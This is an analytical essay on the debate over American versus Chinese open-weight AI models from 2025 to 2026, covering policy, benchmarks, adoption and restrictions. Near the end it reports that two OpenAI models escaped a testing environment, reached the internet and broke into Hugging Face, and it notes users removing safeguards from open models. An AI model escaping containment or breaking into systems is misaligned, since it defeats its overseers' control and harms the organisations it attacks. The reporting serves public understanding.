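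The limit creates a problem that neither the op-ed nor the paper fully solves. Open models attract users partly by being close to the frontier. Once frontier models can help with biological weapons, an American developer that respects the limit must hold back its best models, and a Chinese developer might not. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rival powers to share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, which would help if China acted on it. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a closed model, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone trying to make biological weapons. If open models trailed by about eight months, they would reach that level around the start of 2026.

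Limiting the release of weights also doesn't settle whether to follow the op-ed's advice on training methods. A lab can withhold one dangerous model and publish the rest, but a published method for teaching models to reason can help people train dangerous models as well as safe ones.

Brooks thought caution like Schmidt's put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August, he argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of harm. Licensing and liability rules favour closed developers, who keep control of their models and can more easily show that they comply. He warned that a "digital feudalism" could result if the best models were kept behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

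This is a fair complaint about rules written with closed models in mind. But it does not address irreversibility, because developers cannot recall a model's weights if evidence arrives after release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of versions of open models with all safeguards deliberately removed by users. It also notes that developers had no shared standard for deciding whether to release a model and each relied on its own judgment.

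Ball and Fist acknowledged more of the danger and looked for other remedies. Ball conceded that some open models might become too dangerous to release, though he thought a ban on open source neither desirable nor possible. Fist doubted that testing American models before release would be enough when developers worldwide were publishing theirs. He wanted "pre-deployment hardening", in which a lab that discovers a new hacking ability in its own model warns the government and uses the model to find and repair the flaws before others can exploit them. Models' success rate in exercises that require breaking into software had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to over 30 percent in 2024. Hardening works best against cyberattacks, because companies can repair software within days, and helps much less against a new biological virus.

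### Who would pay

In a Financial Times interview published on 12 February, Schmidt repeated that most of the leading American models were closed. He added that unless this changed, "China will ultimately become the open-source leader" while the rest of the world became closed-source. He also said that Western universities might be unable to afford closed models and that scientific discoveries would not be made. The Hindu's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for open source AI models amid DeepSeek’s* reports that he wanted investment in open-source technologies to make them more accessible to those universities.

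Universities do need open models, but this is a better argument for open models in general than for American ones. A laboratory in California could run DeepSeek's R1 for the cost of the hardware. It would need an American model only if it distrusted R1 or wanted the training data and code, which neither DeepSeek nor Meta provided.

The accounts of the interview don't specify who should provide the investment. R1 had made private funding harder to find. Ng observed that selling access to models was already a tough business and that open weights were pushing prices down further. Few AI developers had advertising income to rely on, as Meta did.

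The public money under discussion was small. Fist favoured prizes because the government pays only for results and can make openness a condition of winning. He cited the Vesuvius Challenge, which produced an open model that reads carbonised ancient scrolls. He testified that the federal research agencies the committee oversees offered just over $60 million in prizes in 2024, across all fields. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. That prize budget would have covered one or two such training runs, but not the research behind them. Prizes could pay for good open models in drug discovery or materials science, which is mainly what Fist proposed, but they could not keep a general-purpose American model level with Qwen and DeepSeek.

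Ball's idea was much cheaper. He asked why OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their older models, and suspected that they saw it as a low priority and a legal risk. Washington could reduce the legal risk at almost no cost. The companies had already trained these models and seen how people used them, so releasing them would also be safer than releasing a new one. But an old American model would have to compete with the newest Chinese one.

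### The AI Action Plan and OpenAI's open models

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan called for leading American open models built on American values, and argued that such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It let developers choose between open and closed release. Its practical measures mostly concerned access to computing power: a better market for start-ups and academics buying it, and continued work on the National AI Research Resource. It also proposed helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. It included neither the tax credits that CSIS had suggested nor money to train a frontier open model. The plan also called for denying advanced chips to foreign adversaries, so the government, like Fist, treated chip controls and open models as complementary.

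VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* describes the American plan as turning a technical subject into an urgent national concern, and notes that China's action plan, released shortly afterwards, also emphasised open source. There is no evidence that the op-ed influenced the American plan. Ball had a more direct connection to that plan, since he joined the White House's science office in April and helped draft it.

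OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. They were its first open language models in five years, and their Apache licence permits commercial use. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and can run on a single high-end chip, while the smaller can run on a good laptop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised an open model in the spring, after R1. No source traces the decision to Schmidt and Adjodah.

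OpenAI's safety procedure resembled the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Before release, the company trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell below the high-risk threshold in its own rules. Brooks also attributed the approval to gpt-oss being behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. He saw this as a worrying precedent, because a developer that publishes only models its closed ones have overtaken will never offer an open model at the frontier.

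Meanwhile Meta, which Schmidt had named as the American exception, was hesitating about open-source AI. It had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote at the end of July that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, written that summer, Ng found that the best closed models were American, that the best open ones were Chinese, and that many of the Chinese models were ahead of both Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3.

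## What happened to the forecast and the advice, September 2025 to December 2026

In the op-ed, Schmidt and Adjodah worried that the United States could lose its supremacy because of open Chinese models. Schmidt soon made a more specific forecast, saying at the All-In Summit in September 2025 and later on the Moonshots podcast that most countries might end up using Chinese models because they are free.

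The forecast is about adoption, so it could come true even if the best models are still American. Chinese open-source models are free to download. Users still have to pay for chips or a host, but they don't pay the developer, and that saving may be enough to persuade a government with little money to choose these models.

### Schmidt's later statements

In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, published in TIME in December, Schmidt (2025) argued that the United States was in several contests at once. He thought American labs still led the work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that equal or surpass human thinking, while China focused on using AI. He cited a poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37 percent of American workers. The poll is weak evidence about open weights, because people can use AI heavily through closed apps.

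In the same essay, he called on government, industry and research institutions to work together to "reclaim open-source leadership", but did not say who should pay for it. His use of "reclaim" implies that America had already lost that leadership.

In January 2026, Schmidt gave Europeans at Davos a different version of the advice. Slashdot's *Europe Must Invest in Open Source AI or Cede To China*, which quotes Bloomberg, reports that he told them to fund their own open-source labs and deal with high energy prices, or become dependent on Chinese models. He said American companies were largely moving to closed source. A year after the op-ed, he evidently did not expect American open models to meet Europe's needs.

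Schmidt made his most widely shared remark in early May, at a Washington expo run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank he co-founded and chairs. According to the machine transcript in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said he liked having real competitors but disliked China's focus on spreading open-source AI around the world. He said this made the technology "largely uncontrolled and not controlled in any way by us".

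The clip became a trending topic in China on 25 June. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) confirmed that it was genuine and reported in its headline that Schmidt strongly disliked Chinese open-source AI because "we" do not control it. The headline omitted his first complaint, that hardly anyone controls it, which made him sound concerned only with American power.

Later in the talk, he explained the first complaint, saying that someone could add dangerous capabilities to the weights of DeepSeek V4, released about a week earlier, without anyone knowing. With the big American closed models, he said, "we know who to call". He feared that a lone actor could become a new kind of terrorist, and he wanted an international agreement to prevent it. He had said much the same to Noema in May 2024.

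More American open models would do little about these two complaints, because Washington could not recall or track their weights either. Wanting control is a reason to prefer closed models, whatever country they come from. American open models might still carry American values, which Schmidt also wanted, and reduce dependence on Chinese developers.

Schmidt repeated his forecast at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reported that he said China was about six months behind and most countries would use Chinese models. It also reported that he did not regard China as an enemy and wanted cooperation. The paper has reason to emphasise those remarks, but the forecast and the six-month estimate both match what he said in May.

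Both times, he described the gap as having shrunk from one or two years. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in December 2024 that China had already caught up. Amodei's January 2025 estimate of seven to ten months is a more reliable baseline. If that estimate and Schmidt's from October 2026 were both right, the gap had narrowed by only a few months in nearly two years.

### How far open models trail

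The best measurement of the gap between open and closed models comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The best open model at the time of testing was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI looked for the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases.

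| Type of test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 resembled | Released | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 |
| Longer exercises on cyber ranges (simulated networks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 |

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in earlier internal tests, so open models were catching up. They were further behind on the longer exercises, which require a model to carry out many steps in sequence. Those exercises are closer to a real attack, and probably to the work that companies want from agents, so the seven-month gap on them may be the more useful figure.

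A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and resembled models from before the jump. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, open models would reach the April level between August and November, but that lag was measured before the jump and does not reliably predict how long open models will take to match it.

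In mid-July Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3, which soon gave GLM-5.2 a strong competitor. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot priced K3 well below the closed models it competed with. AISI's estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and cyber tasks, so it can't show how K3 compares with the frontier on other work.

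The gap looks smaller in a broader comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in April that China had nearly closed its gap with the United States in Arena scores, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Arena scores are based on which of two unnamed models' answers people prefer, so a model can score well on everyday questions and still fail at long technical tasks. The index also compares the two countries' best models, whether open or closed, so it supports Schmidt's claim about China better than it supports any claim about open weights.

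These results suggest that the op-ed's description of Chinese models as rivals to the best closed models was about as accurate in mid-2026 as it had been in January 2025. Chinese models were close behind the best American ones.

### Who uses Chinese models

The clearest sign of adoption comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. On 18 July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the top five models there by weekly token usage were all Chinese. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all had open weights.

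OpenRouter's ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it understates the popularity of closed American models. It also leaves out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, so it understates the use of open models too. Counting tokens favours cheap models, because developers choose them for bulk work such as reading thousands of documents. Even with five Chinese models at the top, Chinese models may not handle most of the traffic, since American usage could be spread over many models lower down.

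The ranking also can't confirm that most countries will use Chinese models, because it records which models developers choose, not where those developers are. The ranking does show that Chinese open models had become a normal choice for people who pay for AI by the token and can easily compare prices.

American companies were among them. Axios reported that businesses had begun moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared, because most corporate work does not need the smartest model available. Replit, an American company that lets people build software by describing it, was testing K3 that month. Fortune (2026) quotes Michele Catasta of Replit calling it "pretty exceptional" at design. Schmidt stresses price and poorer countries in his forecast, but low prices and the freedom to adapt a model also appeal to companies that could afford the alternatives.

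The ranking gives less support to the op-ed's unstated claim that the supplier of open models gains a lasting advantage. Five different companies held the top five places, and DeepSeek, which had seemed far ahead of other open developers in January 2025, was only one of them. Developers on OpenRouter can easily change models, and they seem to have done so. Chinese companies as a group had gained a strong position, but a better American model could presumably win those developers over just as quickly. The ranking is poor evidence of how readily large organisations change models, and Fist had thought they might be slower to do so.

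Chinese developers showed little sign of giving up open source. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. DeepSeek said it would not become closed-source, and recently raised about $16 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. But investors who put in that much will eventually want a return, and DeepSeek could change its mind.

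### American open models

Schmidt invested some of his own money in Reflection AI, an American start-up that was planning to build large open models, in line with the op-ed's advice. On 9 October 2025 Reflection announced a $2 billion funding round led by Nvidia, with Schmidt among the investors, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised the company. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding* put the company's value at $8 billion.

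Schmidt therefore had a financial interest in American open models when he wrote for TIME two months later, and the author's note did not mention it. But he had given the same advice in January, well before this round, so the investment doesn't explain his view.

The deal is also a partial answer to the question of who would pay. Two billion dollars is more than thirty times what the federal research agencies in Fist's testimony offered in prizes in 2024. Nvidia has a good reason to spend it, because every organisation that runs an open model needs chips, which Nvidia sells. Like Meta, it does not need to make money from the models themselves.

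Even with funding, Reflection did not produce a leading model quickly. It released its first, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026, a year after the funding round. In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the release had been later still, in late January 2027, partly because the computing power Reflection needed, at a data centre called Colossus 2, had come online only in June.

FutureSearch estimates that Reflection would have to multiply its score by about 2.6 to match the leading open model, and gives it an 8 percent chance of taking first place before 2028. The ratio depends on how the benchmark assigns points, so it does not mean that the leader is 2.6 times as capable. Beam also may not be Reflection's best effort, since The Information had reported that the company planned a larger model for early 2027. Still, a well-funded American company had entered the field and scored far below the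 leader.

There were other American entrants. In his May talk Schmidt named Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron as open models with American values, and said he was excited about a couple of start-ups working on better ones. FutureSearch also lists Meta and Thinking Machines among the American companies advancing open models. None of these companies had a model in OpenRouter's top five in July.

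America was producing more open models, as the op-ed had urged, but its leading labs still generally kept the weights of their most capable models private. The op-ed's comparison between open Chinese models and closed American ones remained fair for the most capable models. American and Chinese developers of open models competed mostly over the cheaper, adaptable models that businesses use for routine work.

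### The dispute over restrictions

The success of Chinese models revived the question of whether Washington should restrict open weights. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in July that American labs were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they feared the competition. That fear may be part of their motive, but they could also be worried about misuse.

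On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Reflection, but not Anthropic. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

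These requests overlap with the op-ed's advice and improve on it by including datasets. But the signatories did not promise to publish their own best models, or to share their training methods as Schmidt and Adjodah had urged, so OpenAI and Google could sign without changing anything they did. The letter never mentions China, so its defence of open weights applies equally to China's Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron.

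Fortune considered why companies would want Chinese models to stay available. Replit and similar companies build their products on other developers' models, so they benefit from cheap ones. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since cheap open models compete with what it sells. Fortune suggested that OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models companies can offer. The Trump administration had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol later that month.

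The signatories also called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, though they accepted that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models. This position was compatible with OpenAI's earlier complaint about DeepSeek, but the company now opposed sweeping restrictions on the technique itself. Legitimate distillation and misappropriation are hard to tell apart because training on a closed model's answers is technically the same with or without permission.

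The signatories conceded that open weights carry distinct safety risks, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. OpenAI gave them a good example that month when it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode released on 28 July, the host Sebastian Mallaby noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

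Mallaby took this to mean that China had helped to maintain Western cybersecurity. This slightly overstates China's role, because an organisation can use an open-weight model without any help from its developer. A company that runs a model on its own machines can study an attack without sending sensitive records to an outsider, and without a closed developer refusing its questions about malicious code. An American open model would have offered the same advantages, but a Chinese one might have been the better choice, since the most capable open model AISI had tested on cyber tasks was Chinese.

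The incident also supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail dangerously, since the intruders were OpenAI's models. But it doesn't show that open weights are safe. The skills that help a defender trace a break-in can help someone else commit one, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that users can remove an open model's guardrails. Before talks between Donald Trump and Xi, Hall argued in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models exposed the limits of safeguards that developers control. The argument that open models help defenders is also much weaker for biological weapons, which the letter does not discuss and which Schmidt and his co-authors had treated as a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

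FutureSearch reports that the White House exempted American open models from security reviews before release, which removed a possible source of delay for Reflection. The exemption follows the op-ed's advice, but it is odd from a safety standpoint. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 when the government objected, but a developer can't withdraw an open model after release, so a review beforehand is the government's only chance to prevent harm. The exemption makes sense while American open models are well behind the frontier, as Beam is, but becomes harder to defend if the op-ed's advice works and they catch up.

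Chinese models got a less friendly reception. FutureSearch cites an October report that the Department of Homeland Security had banned DeepSeek. Such bans may be reasonable for sensitive government work, given the risk of backdoors. But they don't apply in Jakarta or Nairobi, and Schmidt's forecast was mainly about what people in places like these would choose.
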